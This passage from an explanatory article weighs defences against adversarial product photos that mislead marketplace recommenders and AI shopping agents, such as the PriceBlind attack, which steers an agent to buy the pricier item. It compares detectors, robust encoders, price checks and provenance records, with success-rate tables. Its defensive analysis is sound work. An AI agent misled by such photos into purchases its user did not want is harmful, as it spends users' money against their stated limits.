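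Amazon reports that 93% of its fully automated decisions in the second half of 2023 were accurate. If a marketplace wanted 93% of its flags for adversarial photos to be right while catching 42 such photos, it could wrongly flag only about three clean photos in the whole million. Neither people nor software came close to that in published tests. A flag would therefore have to lead to a further check or a request for a new photo, not automatic punishment.

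### Software that looks first

A program can examine every upload, and it doesn't miss a larger share of altered images when they are rare. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for recommenders, first released in 2023. One network redraws the uploaded photo, which should remove any perturbation. A second network then measures the distance between the redrawn photo and the upload in an embedding. Redrawing hardly changes a clean photo, so a large distance suggests that someone has altered the upload.

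The researchers tested the detector on 2,000 product images from Amazon, half of them altered. At an attack strength of 8/255, it correctly classified 88% of menswear images and 95% of images from a broader fashion collection. At 16/255, those figures were about 95% and 97%. Many honest sellers on a marketplace have poor cameras, so a detector also needs to tolerate harmless grain. When the researchers added heavy random noise to clean fashion photos, the detector's accuracy stayed at 95%, compared with 72% for an older detector.

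These accuracies are high for a test set in which half the images are altered, but the detector would still raise many false alarms in a shop. If it is equally accurate on clean and altered images, then at its best accuracy, 97%, it would flag 97 of the 100 altered photos and about 33,500 clean ones. At 88%, it would flag 88 altered photos and about 117,000 clean ones.

The detector could still make reviewers more useful. After the better of these two screenings, reviewers would check 33,600 photos instead of a million, and about one in 350 would be altered instead of one in 10,000. At the rates from Zhao and colleagues' experiment, they would flag 41 altered photos and about 670 clean ones, so roughly one flag in 17 would be right. This assumes that people and software make unrelated mistakes, but both may wrongly flag a badly compressed photo.

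A marketplace can also combine evidence from all of a seller's photos. Suppose a check catches 42% of altered photos and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and its errors are independent. A seller who uploads ten altered photos has an 86% chance of getting at least three flags, compared with about one in 9,000 for a seller with ten clean photos. One bad camera could cause several false flags for the same seller, so the real difference would be smaller. Amazon already links signals across accounts and listings to find fraud, though it doesn't say whether those signals include signs of altered pixels.

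Detectors' greatest weakness is that attackers adapt. Yin and colleagues tested detection only on two standard attacks, which aimed to disrupt recommendations in general and did not take the detector into account. According to Zhang and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers who knew of ten detection methods could evade all of them. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020. A high score against attackers unaware of the detector is therefore a poor guide to how long it would remain useful.

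Keeping its detector secret may help a marketplace for a while. Attackers can test a photo privately on a public assistant, but to test it against a secret detector they have to upload it to the marketplace, which leaves a record. Amazon also requires new sellers to prove their identity, so replacing a suspended account takes some effort.

### Protecting the choice instead of finding the photo

A marketplace can also try to make altered photos harmless without identifying them. It could clean every photo before a model processes it, use an encoder that is harder to mislead, or check the model's choice against other information. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* tested several such defences against PriceBlind, an attack that makes an agent buy the more expensive of two products. The last column shows how often the agent chose correctly without an attack.

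| Defence | Expensive product chosen under attack | Correct choice without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 72% | 94% |
| Slight blur | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Separate price check | 12% | 88% |
| Separate price check with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Compression removed little of the attack's effect, even though it was heavier than the compression that nearly disabled Seip and Hein's attack when they hadn't prepared it for compression. A marketplace can't assume that routine processing will remove an attack from its photos.

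Robust-CLIP is an encoder with further training on adversarial images, and AdPO trains a VLM to prefer the answers it would give to clean images. Both defences helped, but PriceBlind still succeeded more than half the time. The study suggests that such training mainly protects against arbitrary shifts in an embedding, whereas PriceBlind moves the photo's embedding towards those of real cheap products.

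The separate price check was much more effective because it doesn't rely on the agent's impression of the page. Before the agent can buy anything, another program verifies that the choice meets the user's price limit or another key condition. The seller's photo can make a coffee machine look like good value, but it can't change the number in the price field. According to the study, attackers could try to mislead the software that reads prices from the screen. A marketplace could avoid that problem by taking prices from its own database.

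This check helps only when a program can verify part of the user's request. It would enforce "buy the cheapest" but not determine which of two watches looks more elegant. The price could still serve as a warning in that case. If the model describes a $50 watch as a luxury brand, the system could ask a person to look at the listing, as the study recommends when pictures and text conflict.

The combined defence has a cost on pages without an attack, where correct choices fall from 96% to 87%. That is 18 more failures in 200 purchases. If a share *a* of pages contains an attack, and every failure is equally bad, the defence reduces the total number of failures only when:

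$$0.09a + 0.13(1-a) < 0.82a + 0.04(1-a)$$

This holds when *a* is greater than about 11%. For AdPO, which loses only one percentage point on clean pages, the threshold is about 3%. These estimates are rough because the study reports rounded figures and some failures may be blocked purchases that the user can retry. Still, if adversarial photos are as rare as 100 in a million, running the strictest defence on every purchase would probably cause more trouble than it prevents. It makes more sense for expensive orders, or for choices where the photo and the price don't match.

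A cleaning step that doesn't harm honest listings avoids most of this problem. The redrawing network in Yin and colleagues' system comes close to this. With clean photos, the recommender placed the right product in a user's top ten 42.6% of the time, with or without redrawing. The network also weakened attacks that promote one product. An insider version of Liu and Larson's attack at 8/255 raised the product's average score by 2.87 points without redrawing and by 0.08 with it. But against a strong attack that disrupts the whole recommender, redrawing alone raised the top-ten rate only from zero to 9%. Adding random resizing and padding raised it to 27%. As with the detector, attackers who prepare for the cleaning step could do better.

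Using a different encoder may help too. PriceBlind succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, the encoder it targeted, but in a preliminary test it succeeded 45% of the time on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. A marketplace could run photos through two dissimilar encoders and look more closely at those with very different results, although an attacker could target both.

### Keeping originals and recording where photos come from

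Detection is far easier with a clean version for comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' side-by-side test, all three assistants picked out the altered image. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because three models guessing at random would all be right one time in eight, and the researchers report no success rate over many pairs. They also told the models that one of the two images was altered, which a marketplace wouldn't know.

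Marketplaces can keep sellers' earlier uploads for such comparisons. If a seller starts with an unaltered photo and later replaces it with an altered copy, subtracting one image from the other may be enough to reveal the change. Amazon's system already detects when a seller uploads the same set of images again, so it makes some comparison with earlier uploads. Keeping the seller's original file, as well as the compressed version on the page, would also preserve evidence that processing might remove. A careful seller could avoid this comparison by uploading the altered photo first.

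Warehouse photos could fill that gap, because the seller doesn't control them. The marketplace could calculate embeddings for the listing photo and its own photo of the same watch. If only the listing photo's embedding is close to a Rolex's, someone should examine the listing. Differences in lighting and packaging would cause false alarms, and the method can't cover goods that sellers ship themselves. Amazon describes its warehouse comparison as a search for damage, so this would be a new use.

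Marketplaces could also use provenance records, which document an image's origin. Zhang and colleagues point to cryptographic checks that tie an image to the device that captured it. The camera signs the file with a secret key, and the marketplace verifies the signature. If anyone has changed even one pixel since the file was signed, the signature no longer matches. This check would work equally well against faint and strong perturbations, and reviewers wouldn't need to see any noise.

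However, honest sellers usually edit their product photos. They crop them, correct the colours and replace the background with pure white. A useful system therefore has to show which edits the seller made, and some research cited by Zhang and colleagues aims to prove that an image has been changed only in permitted ways. Many legitimate photos would also lack a record because they come from older cameras or a manufacturer's archive. If a marketplace rejected all of them, it would turn away far more honest sellers than attackers. It could instead ask for a signed photo only when a listing already looks suspicious.
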